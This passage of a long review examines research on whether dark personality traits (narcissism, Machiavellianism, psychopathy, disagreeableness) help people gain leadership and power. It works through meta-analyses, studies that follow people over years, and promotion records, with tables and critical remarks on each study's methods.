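- narcissism and emergence, 0.16
- narcissism and extraversion, 0.55, from 42 samples with 28,345 people
- extraversion and emergence, 0.33, from an earlier meta-analysis

The standard formula for the effect of narcissism with extraversion held constant gives

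β = (0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03,

which is practically zero. In other words, narcissists are no more likely to emerge as leaders than equally outgoing people who are not narcissistic. This does not depend much on the exact overlap between narcissism and extraversion. Grijalva and colleagues estimate that this overlap mostly lies between 0.43 and 0.65 in different settings, and putting those two values into the formula gives 0.02 and −0.09.

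Extraversion includes assertiveness, and narcissism questionnaires measure something close to it, so holding extraversion constant also removes part of narcissism. Narcissists do have an advantage over the average person, but it seems to come from their extraversion, which many modest, pleasant people share. These studies detected no additional advantage from entitlement or self-importance.

Among people who already lead, the relationship between narcissism and effectiveness depends on who rates the leader. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, excluding leaders' ratings of themselves, the raw correlation between the two was 0.02 (95% interval -0.01 to 0.04). The next table shows the results by type of rater.

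| Who rated the leader | Samples | People | Raw *r* (95% interval) | Corrected *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 11 | 1,941 | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.25) | 0.29 |
| Supervisors | 19 | 3,390 | 0.03 (-0.01 to 0.06) | 0.04 |
| Subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | 0.12 |
| Peers | 8 | 1,523 | 0.01 (-0.04 to 0.06) | 0.02 |

Narcissistic leaders think they are good at the job, while their supervisors and peers rate them as about average. Subordinates rate them slightly above average, although the intervals for the three groups of observers overlap.

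The average could also be near zero because moderate narcissists lead best and those at either extreme do worse. Grijalva and colleagues tested this with six sets of American employees, 1,713 people in all, whose supervisors had rated their leadership. The data came from Hogan Assessment Systems, a company that sells personality tests and employed one of the paper's authors. The employees had answered 14 true-or-false items on narcissism, mixed into a longer questionnaire.

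The relationship bent in the predicted direction in all six sets, but the bend was statistically significant in only two. The pooled size of the bend was -0.06 (95% interval -0.11 to -0.01), or about 0.4% of the variation in effectiveness. There was almost no bend in the largest set, 798 people in a pharmaceutical business. Extraversion explained the link with emergence but not the bend.

Their explanation is that questionnaires mix mild signs of narcissism with severe ones. Many people agree that they have a natural talent for influencing others, and such confidence may help a leader. Only strongly narcissistic people tend to agree that they usually show off when they get the chance. On this account, moderate scorers have the confidence without much of the vanity. The idea is reasonable and fits their results for individual items in three of the six sets, but the effect is too small to be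 much use in choosing managers.

Correlations are much larger for measures of mistreatment than for measures of effectiveness. The Virginia Tech meta-analyses in *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) found a correlation of 0.44 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.58) between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, based on 24 samples with 5,498 people. O'Boyle and colleagues found almost the same corrected correlation, 0.43, between narcissism and misconduct. The 2025 meta-analyses also found a correlation of 0.13 between destructive leadership and followers' own narcissism, so the ratings may partly depend on who gives them or on which followers such leaders attract.

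Narcissism can be closely linked to destructive behaviour but hardly at all to supervisors' ratings, perhaps because a leader can treat people badly and still meet targets.

### Machiavellianism

There is little evidence on whether Machiavellians rise at work. Across 57 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues found that Machiavellians perform slightly worse at their jobs on average, but this does not show whether they get promoted. They also describe earlier research in which Machiavellians had relatively successful careers, especially in loosely organised workplaces, and did less well as the structure became tighter.

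The best-known direct test, *Do bad guys get ahead or fall behind?* (Spurk, Keller and Hirschi, 2016), is a single German survey of 793 employees early in their careers. Narcissism was associated with higher salaries, and Machiavellianism with holding a leadership position and being satisfied with one's career, according to the news story *Study links narcissism and psychopathy to career success* (2015).

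On its own, psychopathy was unrelated to salary or position, and psychopathic employees were slightly less satisfied with their careers. With narcissism and Machiavellianism held constant, psychopathy was associated with lower salary, lower position and lower career satisfaction.

Holding the other traits constant also affects the result for Machiavellianism. In O'Boyle and colleagues' data, Machiavellianism and psychopathy have a corrected correlation of 0.59, so most people who score high on one score above average on the other. The German result applies to people who are more manipulative than average but no more psychopathic. They may well do better than other Machiavellians, but they are not typical.

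The survey also measured personality and position at the same time, so it can't show whether manipulative people become managers or managing people makes someone more cynical about them. Only a prospective study could distinguish these explanations.

A more recent University of Johannesburg survey of 406 working people, *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* (2025), had contrasting results on satisfaction. Those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy felt less successful in their careers, while narcissism made no significant difference. Both surveys used the Dirty Dozen, a questionnaire with only four statements per trait, so the choice of questionnaire does not explain the disagreement.

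The South African sample consisted of people who were easy to reach, and they judged their own success. The survey did not test whether they had reached senior positions. A cynical person may feel unsuccessful in a job that others would envy, and would then look the same in the data as someone whose career had gone badly.

The evidence that Machiavellians get ahead comes mainly from one survey of young employees in one country. Better questionnaires alone may not improve on it. O'Boyle and colleagues note that coworkers' reports are of limited help, because the more skilled a manipulator is, the less likely anyone is to notice. They also suggest that intelligence may matter, since a clever Machiavellian can better foresee where a scheme will lead. If so, an average over all Machiavellians would hide a minority who do very well.

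### Dark traits compared with ordinary ones

Broad personality traits predict leadership better than the dark triad does. Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002), in *Personality and leadership*, pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples, counting both emergence and effectiveness as leadership:

| Big Five trait | Correlation with leadership |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 |
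| Openness | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | -0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 |

The five traits together had a correlation of 0.48 with leadership, accounting for about 23% of the variation. Agreeableness, the trait most relevant to ruthlessness, had a slightly positive correlation with leadership, so people who are cold, selfish and quarrelsome have, if anything, a small disadvantage.

Differences in how outgoing and conscientious people are help explain why the dark traits relate differently to leadership. In the student sample described earlier, narcissists had the best combination for someone who wants to lead, because they were outgoing without being careless. Psychopaths were also outgoing, but their lower conscientiousness may partly cancel that benefit. Machiavellians were not especially outgoing.

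Javalagi, Newman and Li (2024), in *Personality and Leadership*, extended this work with a much larger international collection of 120 samples (32,579 people) for leadership emergence and 116 samples (42,487 people) for effectiveness. They found that people high in honesty-humility were more effective leaders, even after accounting for the Big Five. Because low honesty-humility overlaps so much with the dark triad, this is evidence against the idea that leaders need a dark side to do the job well, but it does not show that companies are more likely to choose honest people.

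Javalagi and colleagues also found that agreeable leaders were more effective because they showed more consideration for the people under them. Conscientious leaders were more effective because they gave the work more structure, for instance by making clear who should do what. Extraverts benefited from both kinds of behaviour. Agreeableness and extraversion predicted effectiveness better in collectivist societies, where people put more value on their ties to a group, so results from American companies may not hold everywhere.

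### A test against money

Most of these studies depend on somebody's opinion of a leader, which a manipulative leader would try to influence. Charm has less effect on investment returns, which Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner used in *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2018), a study of 101 managers. They judged each manager's dark traits from nonverbal behaviour in interviews and compared these judgements with the fund's returns between 2005 and 2015, which included the financial crisis.

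Managers who showed more psychopathic tendencies earned lower returns, and more narcissistic managers earned less for the risk they took. People often assume that coldness and nerve help in finance, so this is a fairly demanding test of the popular belief that such traits help people succeed.

The study's weak point is its measure of personality, since coders who watch expressions and gestures may mistake a stiff or arrogant manner for psychopathic traits. All 101 people were already running hedge funds, so the study cannot show whether such traits helped any of them win the job or attract investors.

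## Do ruthless people gain more power when they are followed over years?

Disagreeable students go on to gain about as much power at work as agreeable ones, according to two studies of American graduates. These two studies are the best evidence on the question, and most other studies that tracked people over time are consistent with them. A few found small advantages for distrustful or uncaring employees. The best-known contrary finding, that narcissists become chief executives sooner, depends on personality tests that people took when they already had the job.

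### Why measure the trait first?

Most of the studies in the previous section measured personality and position at the same time, so the job may have shaped the personality. A prospective study avoids this problem by measuring the trait first and the outcome years later.

Starting early also means the sample includes people who will never advance far in their careers. A survey of executives leaves out ruthless people who lost a job at 30 and never became executives.

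A prospective study still does not prove that selfishness causes people to gain power. Rich parents, for example, might make their children both more selfish and better connected. Selfish students would then rise faster even if selfishness did not help them.

### Two studies of American graduates

*People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) reports two prospective studies. Students at American universities had filled in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, for extra course credit. The researchers contacted them again in 2018, at least ten years later and 14 years later on average. The larger study had 457 participants, of whom 139 had been taking a master's degree in business and the rest had been undergraduates. The smaller study had 214 other participants, nearly all former undergraduates.

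In the larger study, about a third of those contacted replied. Their personalities as students had not differed from non-respondents', so selective replies probably did not distort the result. The researchers had also published their analysis plans in advance, which left them less room to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

They wanted to measure power and not simply success. A lawyer can have a prestigious, well-paid job and still have little say in her own firm. Participants in the larger study answered questions about three things:

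- their influence over important decisions
- their control over subordinates, such as the ability to punish or reward them
- their rank, calculated as their own level divided by the number of levels in the organisation

People may exaggerate their own importance, so in the smaller study 540 coworkers also rated the participants' influence. Their ratings largely agreed with the participants' own, with correlations of 0.67 for influence within a department and 0.55 for influence in the whole organisation. Participants did not rate themselves higher than their coworkers did. However, participants had supplied the coworkers' addresses and may have left out people who disliked them.

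The table shows how well each trait predicted power, with 95% intervals. A coefficient of 0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher on the trait had, on average, 0.25 standard deviations more power, with the other trait held constant.

| Trait as a student | Larger study (457 people) | Smaller study (214 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (-0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (-0.12 to 0.15) |
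| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

Outgoing students clearly gained more power. If these coefficients are treated as correlations, a student in the more outgoing half had about a 58% chance of ending up in the more powerful half, compared with about 51% for a student in the more disagreeable half.

Anderson and colleagues found that being unpleasant was no handicap either: "Nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals." They point out that this counts against theories in which groups give power to the people who will use it best. Disagreeable leaders tend to do a lot of damage, so a well-functioning organisation should keep them out of power, but these employers did not.

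The studies do not rule out a very small advantage. The average of the two coefficients for disagreeableness, weighted toward the more precise one, is about 0.04, with an interval from -0.04 to 0.11. That range includes the pooled correlation of 0.07 between psychopathy and leadership emergence from the previous section, but the large advantage implied by the saying "nice guys finish last" is well outside it.

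### Looking for exceptions

Disagreeableness could help some people gain power even if its average effect is near zero. For example, moderately disagreeable people might gain the most because very agreeable people let others exploit them and very disagreeable people end up isolated. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by adding the square of disagreeableness to the regression. A negative coefficient on the square would mean that power rises and then falls as disagreeableness increases.

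In the larger study the coefficient was -0.054 (-0.12 to 0.01), which is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. In the smaller study it was -0.004 (-0.14 to 0.13). If there is a best level of disagreeableness, it makes little difference.

Disagreeable people did not do statistically significantly better in more combative workplaces, as measured by participants' ratings of how well words such as "harsh", "suspicious" and "selfish" described their organisation's culture. The estimates leaned towards their doing better, with a coefficient of 0.069 (-0.01 to 0.16) in the larger study and 0.03 (-0.13 to 0.18) in the smaller one. People in combative workplaces generally reported less power, whatever their personality.

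This test is weaker than the main one. The average rating for combativeness was about 3 on a seven-point scale, so few participants can have worked in very cutthroat workplaces. Studies also need far more people to detect a difference between groups than to detect an overall effect. The test could easily have missed a modest advantage in, say, an aggressive trading firm.

The researchers also checked whether the result for disagreeableness depended on sex, ethnicity, age, type of degree, time in the organisation, the organisation's size or how often people had changed employers. None of these made a significant difference, although the previous section described some evidence that psychopathic men and women fare differently.

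### Two effects that cancel out

In the smaller study, participants and their coworkers also rated how the participants behaved at work. The ratings covered four kinds of behaviour that theorists regard as routes to power: intimidating others, building alliances with influential people, being generous and caring, and being good at the job. The next table shows how each behaviour correlated with power and with the personality traits measured years earlier.

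| Behaviour at work | With power | With earlier disagreeableness | With earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidation | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Alliance-building | 0.49 | -0.09 | 0.37 |
| Generosity | 0.36 | -0.23 | 0.21 |
| Competence | 0.45 | -0.11 | 0.28 |

Intimidation, generosity, competence and alliance-building all went with more power, and extraverts showed more of all four. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, but intimidation had the weakest link with power. They were also less generous, and they did not differ significantly from others in competence or alliance-building. The popular image of the schemer who out-manoeuvres nicer colleagues therefore does not fit these data.

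Anderson and colleagues then estimated how much power disagreeable people gained by intimidating others and lost by being less generous. Each estimate multiplies the effect of disagreeableness on the behaviour by the effect of the behaviour on power. For each standard deviation of disagreeableness, intimidation raised power by 0.114 (0.05 to 0.19) and lack of generosity lowered it by 0.156 (0.08 to 0.26). The two effects add up to about -0.04, which is close to zero.

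The figure for intimidation, 0.114, is the product of two steps. Disagreeableness correlated with intimidation at 0.22, so the second step, from intimidation to power, has to be about 0.5, even though intimidation and power correlated at only 0.21. The second step is probably larger because the calculation compares people who are equally generous. Intimidating people are usually less generous, so the simple correlation hides much of the power they gain from intimidation. On these numbers, a boss who frightens some people and does favours for others would gain more power than one who only frightens people.

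That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, in 2018, so it is unclear which came first. Intimidation may bring power, but having power, such as control over bonuses, also makes it easier to intimidate people. The same coworkers often rated both behaviour and influence, and someone who admires a colleague may give them high ratings on everything.

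### Who was in the sample, and who was not

The participants were about 38 years old on average, and in the larger study over 90% were between 28 and 44, so few of them can have led a large firm. The studies therefore show who gets ahead in the first half of a career, mostly in the middle ranks of organisations. Ruthlessness could still matter in the last few promotions, where fewer posts make the competition harder.

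Anderson and colleagues mention other limits. All the participants had attended selective American universities, and results from such a uniformly able group may understate how much competence matters. The studies also covered only gaining power, not keeping it. In the larger study, the researchers excluded people in organisations with fewer than five employees, including the self-employed and the founders of very small companies.

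Very few participants can have been extremely disagreeable. In the larger study, the average score was 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in a group of 457 would score 4 or more. The result applies to students who called themselves somewhat colder and more quarrelsome than their classmates, and is little evidence about the few extreme cases that books on corporate psychopaths focus on.

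Disagreeableness also overlaps only partly with the dark triad, because it leaves out boldness and the outgoing manner of many narcissists. Both are closer to extraversion, which did predict power, so narcissists might well have risen faster than average in these studies.

### Antisocial and narcissistic graduates in Belgium

A Belgian study by Wille, De Fruyt and De Clercq (2013) came closer to examining the dark triad. It used data on Flemish students who answered a 240-item personality questionnaire in 1994, three months before graduating. Fifteen years later, 247 of the original 934 answered it again and gave details of their careers.

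The researchers built scores for antisocial and narcissistic tendencies by adding up answers on narrower traits, because the questionnaire was not a test of dark traits. The antisocial score, for example, combined low trust, low modesty, low altruism and impulsiveness with assertiveness and a high energy level.

The graduates took the same test twice, so the study shows how much the timing of the test matters. The table gives the correlations between their test scores and their career outcomes in 2009, controlling for sex.

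| Tendency and outcome in 2009 | Personality in 1994 | Personality in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial and managerial level | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Antisocial and number of subordinates | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Antisocial and income | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Narcissistic and managerial level | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Narcissistic and number of subordinates | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Narcissistic and income | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When personality is measured before the career, the correlation between antisocial personality and managerial level falls from 0.32 to 0.13, and the correlation with the number of subordinates almost disappears. A reader who saw only the right-hand column would overestimate how well antisocial people do in management.

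Some of that drop is expected because people change over 15 years. The two antisocial scores correlated at 0.66, so if only current personality mattered, the 1994 score should correlate with managerial level at about 0.66 × 0.32 = 0.21. The actual correlation was 0.13. The lower figure would fit with managers becoming more antisocial as they rose, but in a sample of this size the difference could be chance.

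None of the correlations in the 1994 column met the researchers' threshold for significance, which they made strict because they ran so many tests. But with about 240 people, the plausible range for the 0.13 correlation runs from roughly 0 to 0.25, so a modest advantage for antisocial graduates is quite possible. Some of that advantage would come from the assertiveness and energy included in the score. Before any adjustment for sex, holding extraversion constant reduces the correlation from 0.16 to about 0.11.

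The Flemish results for plain disagreeableness are close to the American ones on power but not on pay. Students low in agreeableness did not have more subordinates later (the correlation with agreeableness was -0.01), and the link with managerial level was weak (-0.12). They did earn slightly more, as agreeableness in 1994 correlated at -0.16 with income in 2009, or about -0.12 with sex held constant.

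Anderson and colleagues repeated their analysis with personality measured in 2018, at the same time as power, and still found no link between disagreeableness and power. The higher correlations in the right-hand column may therefore be specific to the Flemish sample or to the mixture of traits in its antisocial score.

### Promotions in one company

Researchers who use company records don't have to rely on people's own reports of how powerful they are. Kordsmeyer, Speer and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of Employees' Big Five Personality Traits on Internal Promotions*, studied 1,774 employees of a wholesale company that operates in more than 20 European and Asian countries. The employees took a personality test between 2017 and 2022, and 343 of them were later promoted.

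The researchers expected disagreeable employees to do better, partly because a 2005 meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues had found a correlation of -0.05 between agreeableness and promotions in a small number of samples. But in the wholesale company, overall agreeableness made no difference to the chance of promotion once the other four Big Five traits were held constant.

Two of the trait's five components predicted promotion. Employees were slightly more likely to move up if they were less trusting of others, or if they were less deferential and sought more recognition. Employees who scored one point lower on a ten-point trust scale had about 10% higher odds of promotion, which would raise an average chance of 19% to about 21%. With 24 such components tested, about one would look significant by chance alone. Chance could explain the result for deference, but the result for trust was too strong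 to dismiss that way.

Both effects faded when Kordsmeyer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and region. The reason is unclear, because the company had data on age and sex only for the 1,400 employees who still worked there. The adjusted figures presumably leave out about 370 people who had left, and distrustful people may be more likely to leave.

Distrust differs from ruthlessness. A buyer who assumes suppliers are hiding something may be good at the job without cheating anyone.

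Neither agreeableness nor any of its components had a significant effect on promotions into senior management, which are the most relevant to who reaches the top. There were only 109 such promotions, too few to rule out a small effect. Agreeable people did slightly better in promotions to non-managerial jobs, after adjustment for age, sex and region.

Extraversion did not predict promotion overall either, which conflicts with the American results. Employees who liked to take charge, one component of extraversion, had a small advantage after the same adjustment. The difference may come from the time span, since Anderson and colleagues measured what people had accumulated over 14 years and several employers, while this study covered promotions over about four years in one firm. Many of the employees had also taken the test as part of a talent or leadership programme, which gave them some reason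 to present themselves as outgoing and pleasant.

Kordsmeyer and colleagues also describe earlier research with mixed results. Spark and colleagues (2022) found no significant effect of agreeableness on promotion to leadership roles in two samples totalling 12,765 people. But an older study of 266 people by Howard and Bray found that those who were less nurturing reached higher levels of management. Kassis and colleagues found that players in a football club's youth academy who cared less about loyalty, morality and tradition were more likely to move up a year later, although the study included only 80 players.

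The advantages in these studies are small and linked to different traits each time, such as distrust in one study and a lack of nurturing in another. The studies also found null results, so whether ruthless people appear to gain more power depends on which findings one selects.

### Psychopathic traits in New Zealand

Hedwig Eisenbarth, a psychologist at Victoria University of Wellington, has tested the idea that psychopathic people make ideal executives because they ignore emotions and focus on rewards. Her group's earlier study, *Do Psychopathic Traits Predict Professional Success?*, divided psychopathy into fearless dominance (boldness), self-centered impulsivity and coldheartedness, and compared people's scores on each trait with their salaries and their satisfaction with pay, promotion and career. People with more fearless dominance tended to be more successful, while those with more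 self-centered impulsivity tended to be less successful.

The group then looked for the same pattern in a larger, nationally representative survey of 2,969 New Zealanders, measuring outcomes up to a year later. Dolan (2022), in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with lower occupational prestige*, reports that bold people were more satisfied with their jobs and felt more secure in them, while the opposite was true of impulsive people. Both impulsive and coldhearted people had less prestigious occupations. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and time in the current job.

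In this survey, coldheartedness, the part of psychopathy that people usually mean when they call a boss ruthless, was associated with lower occupational prestige. Bolder people felt better about their jobs, but Dolan reports no link between boldness and prestige.

The survey did not include a proper psychopathy questionnaire, so the researchers had to approximate the three traits from other questions. Eisenbarth adds that the traits explained little of the variation in success. A year is also a small part of a career, and the participants were already working when the survey first measured their personality. Prestige also differs from power, since a surgeon has a more prestigious occupation than the manager who decides the hospital's budget.

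### Do narcissists become chief executives faster?

The strongest claim that a dark trait speeds up a career is about narcissism. In *The perks of narcissism*, Rovelli and Curnis (2020) studied 172 Italian chief executives and concluded that the highly narcissistic ones had reached the position sooner. This was equally true in family firms, where kinship might be expected to matter more than self-promotion.

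Ellwood (2021) reports in *Narcissists make their way to CEO positions faster than their counterparts* that each standard deviation of narcissism was associated with a 29% higher likelihood of appointment at a given point in a career. If an average member of the group had a 5% chance of appointment in a certain year, someone one standard deviation more narcissistic would have had about a 6.5% chance. News reports said that narcissists climb 29% faster, which is not quite the same. If the yearly chance stayed constant, raising it by 29% would shorten the average wait by about 22%.

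Rovelli and Curnis studied careers over time, but they measured narcissism only after their subjects had become chief executives. According to Pocket's *How narcissists climb the career ladder quickly*, about 200 chief executives had already taken part in a survey about how they managed their firms. As a follow-up, the researchers asked them to complete the Narcissistic Personality Inventory and compared their scores with the career histories on their CVs.

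A rapid rise may itself raise the narcissism scores of people who are tested afterwards. Agreeing with the statement "I know I am good because everyone keeps telling me so" counts towards a high score, and someone who became a chief executive at 38 may agree because they have probably heard a lot of praise since then. The inventory's statements about leadership are also easier to endorse after a rapid rise. The Flemish study tested people before their careers began, and their narcissistic tendencies correlated only weakly with their managerial level 15 years later.

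Rovelli and Curnis acknowledge that they did not account for the boards that made the appointments. They also did not separate the socially acceptable side of narcissism, such as self-sufficiency and an air of authority, from the exploitative side. If the acceptable side explains the whole result, the study does not show that ruthlessness helps people gain power.

The study also included only people who had become chief executives, 172 in all, so it can show who got there sooner but not who was more likely to get there. A trait could speed up the rise of those who succeed while making success less likely. Suppose 1,000 narcissists and 1,000 modest people start their careers together. The narcissists take big risks and make enemies, so only ten become chief executives, at about 40. Twenty of the modest people make it, at about 50. A survey of those 30 chief executives would show that the narcissists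 rose ten years faster, but not that they were half as likely to reach the position.

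## At which steps of a career could these traits help or hurt?

A trait can have an average effect near zero because it helps at one step of a career and hurts at another. In the American studies, disagreeable graduates gained some power by intimidating people and lost about as much by being less generous. Gains and losses may also offset each other over time, if a trait that helps someone win a leading position later turns colleagues against them.

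The review *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders* (de Vries, 2018) divides a career into six stages: attraction to a job, selection, socialisation, production, promotion and attrition (leaving). The nightmare traits are dishonesty, disagreeableness and carelessness. De Vries argues that they can do the most damage in leaders who are also outgoing and unemotional.

Researchers have studied some of these steps separately, mostly for narcissism. Narcissists are more eager to lead than other people, and they make a strong first impression that then fades. There is much less evidence on Machiavellians and psychopaths.

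### Wanting to lead

People who want to advance in their careers tend to be either very outgoing or less principled, according to VU Amsterdam's *Extraverted and lacking integrity* (2026). The psychologists Bo Wang, Wendy Andrews and Reinout de Vries used the HEXACO model to analyse data from students and working adults. "Integrity" in the title means roughly what the model calls honesty-humility.

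Either extraversion or low integrity was enough for high ambition, and the two did not reinforce each other. Only principled introverts had relatively little ambition. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 250 in each combination of high or low integrity with high or low extraversion. If 10% of the principled introverts apply for management and 20% of everyone else does, there will be 175 applicants. Of these, 100 (57%) will be low in integrity, compared with half of all staff.

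Ambitious people were also more likely to reach senior roles, but the evidence that ambition explains why certain personalities rise was weaker. This is not surprising, because personality would have to affect ambition, which would then have to affect seniority. If low integrity correlated with ambition at 0.3, and ambition with seniority at 0.3, ambition would account for a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between low integrity and seniority. People low in integrity could therefore be clearly more ambitious but only slightly more likely to reach senior roles as a result.

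The same trait goes with political ambition, as van de Wardt et al. (2025) found in *Too honest and humble to run for office?*

In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied all three dark traits in 750 university students in Singapore. The students said whether they planned to become leaders or managers, and about two months later they filled in personality questionnaires, including the Dirty Dozen. The researchers also asked how willing the students were to lead without personal benefit, such as taking charge of a project without expecting any privileges.

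The middle column of the table shows how well each trait predicted the intention to lead, with the other dark and Big Five traits, age and sex held constant.

| Trait | Correlation with intending to lead | Coefficient with other traits held constant | Correlation with willingness to lead without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.27 | 0.20 | -0.31 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.17 | 0.04 | -0.26 |
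| Psychopathy | -0.02 | -0.09 | -0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | -0.10 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Narcissistic students were more likely to intend to lead, even compared with equally outgoing students. But extraversion explained all of narcissists' advantage in leadership emergence. Narcissism may therefore add to the wish to lead, beyond the effect of extraversion, without also adding to the impression people make. Part of the link with wanting to lead comes from the questionnaire's content, though. It includes the statement "I tend to want others to admire me", and leading a group is an obvious way to get admiration.

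Agreeable students were slightly more likely to plan on leading, because they were also more outgoing. Among students who were alike on the other traits, the disagreeable ones were slightly keener to lead. Whether unpleasant people appear more ambitious can therefore depend on whether a study takes extraversion into account.

Students who scored higher on psychopathy were no more eager to lead than other students. The Dirty Dozen questionnaire measured psychopathy less reliably than the other traits, which would make a weak link harder to detect. Still, these data give no reason to think that psychopathic people are more likely than others to apply for leadership positions.

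People who scored higher on any of the three dark traits tended to be less willing to lead without personal benefit, but this willingness was almost unrelated to intending to lead (*r* = 0.06). Kennedy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier meta-analysis, in which selfless people were somewhat more likely to emerge as leaders. Groups may accept such people as leaders even though they don't put themselves forward.

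Employers who take eagerness as a sign of ability may overlook less eager candidates. PsyPost's *Why ambitious leaders may not be as effective as they think* describes research by Shilaan Alzahawi and colleagues that included 472 managers. Ambitious people were more likely to become leaders and thought they were more effective, but their bosses, peers and subordinates rated them no more effective than less ambitious leaders.

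### Wanting admiration

Wanting to lead is only one form of ambition. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) asked Americans how much they wanted status, meaning respect and admiration, and how much they wanted to be liked and accepted. In samples of 281 and 310 people, those higher in any of the three dark traits wanted more status. Psychopathic people may therefore want admiration without particularly wanting to manage anyone.

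The second sample answered longer questionnaires that split each trait into parts. The next table gives correlations calculated from the published test statistics. The correlations in the first column control for the wish to be liked, and those in the second control for friendliness. "Assertive behaviour" means people said they took charge, gave others tasks and stated their opinions.

| Part of the trait | Wish for status | Assertive behaviour |
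|---|---|---|
| Narcissism: self-promotion | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Narcissism: hostile rivalry | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Machiavellianism: confidence | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Machiavellianism: cynicism and deceit | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Machiavellianism: planning | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Psychopathy: boldness | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Psychopathy: meanness | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Psychopathy: impulsiveness | 0.08 | -0.06 |

For each trait, the confident part is more closely related to the wish for status than the hostile part is. The difference is even larger for assertive behaviour, where bold people were much more likely than others to take charge and mean people were hardly more likely. Some of these figures are high because the questionnaires overlap. On the Machiavellianism test, for example, someone who agrees that people look to them to get the job done scores higher on confidence.

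Among people who felt equally well liked, those with dark traits also tended to believe that others respected them more. Mahadevan and Jordan relied on self-reports, so the result may reflect vanity as much as status.

### Choosing an occupation

People choose a line of work before they compete for a senior post. In *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions*, de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues (2026) compared the dark factor D with job interests in six samples totalling 8,409 people from Germany, the United States and Denmark. Some of the Danish data came from official records of people's actual jobs.

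People high in D were less interested in social jobs such as teaching, nursing and therapy, with correlations from -0.50 to -0.21. They were also less interested in artistic work (-0.31 to -0.12). For "enterprising" jobs, which include management and sales, the correlation was positive in the German samples, not significant in the American ones and mixed in the Danish job data. In the University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026), de Hesselle suggests that culture plays a role.

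This fits the low positions of nurses and teachers in Kevin Dutton's list of professions. If ruthless people avoid caring jobs, they must be more common elsewhere, including in management, even if management doesn't attract them. But the effect is probably small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are high in D, and 10% of them take caring jobs, compared with 20% of the others. They then make up 90 of the 810 people in other jobs, or 11%, compared with 10% of all workers.

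The three dark traits also seem to draw people to different careers. In *Niche-specialization at work*, Jonason, Wee and colleagues surveyed two samples of 424 and 274 people and found general support for the prediction that narcissists prefer artistic, enterprising and social careers, psychopaths prefer practical ones, and Machiavellians mainly avoid caring for others. A narcissist who enjoys an audience might happily teach, for example, but a single score for D would not show that preference.

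### Impressing strangers

Psychologists often study first impressions by putting people in a group without a leader and watching who takes over. In such experiments by Brunell and colleagues, narcissistic members said they were more motivated to lead, and both they and the other members were more likely to see them as the leader. But they did not reach their goals in the discussion more often or perform better than the rest, according to a review by Braun (2017), *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations*.

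Narcissists did no better at the task than others, so the group was not simply recognising talent. Its members seem to have responded to how narcissists behaved.

Assertiveness is probably the behaviour that impresses people. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* reports an online study of 364 people who took turns leading short tasks. Six trained raters coded videos of them, and the participants evaluated one another as leaders. Extraverts focused more visibly on the task, which made them look assertive, and the other participants valued assertiveness highly in a leader.

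This result, like the earlier one on extraversion, suggests that callousness adds little to a first impression. A bold person takes charge in the first ten minutes whether or not they care about the others, who have little chance to find out.

Psychopathic people don't seem to have the same effect on their peers. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the small positive correlation found by Landay and colleagues came from measures such as rank and the number of leadership positions held. Peers' ratings of leadership potential had a weak, statistically non-significant negative correlation with psychopathy. If psychopaths do get slightly more leadership positions, they probably get them by impressing superiors or in some other way, not because their peers admire them.

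In laboratory groups, unlike in companies, nobody's salary or workload depends on the choice. But in *Personality Traits and Career Success*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a business solutions firm's personnel records and found that extraverts were also more likely to be promoted there, while neurotic employees were less likely. However, extraversion made no overall difference in the wholesale company studied by Kordsmeyer and colleagues.

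### When colleagues get to know them

Narcissists' advantage in being seen as leaders may fade over a term of teamwork. Braun describes a study by Ong and colleagues of student teams, some of whose members already knew one another. At first, teammates were more likely to see narcissistic students as leaders. Twelve weeks later, this link was no longer statistically significant.

A correlation can lose significance without falling much, especially in a small sample, so the study alone does not prove a decline. But it agrees with the pooled results of Grijalva and colleagues, in which the link between narcissism and emergence was half as strong when raters had known the person for at least a week.

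Narcissists give their colleagues several reasons to change their minds about them. *Narcissistic Leaders–Promise or Peril?* reviews research in which they took credit for other people's work, blamed others for failures and reacted aggressively to criticism. It also notes that narcissistic leaders tend to give themselves more of an organisation's scarce resources. Little of this can show in a job interview, because the candidate and the interviewers have no shared work.

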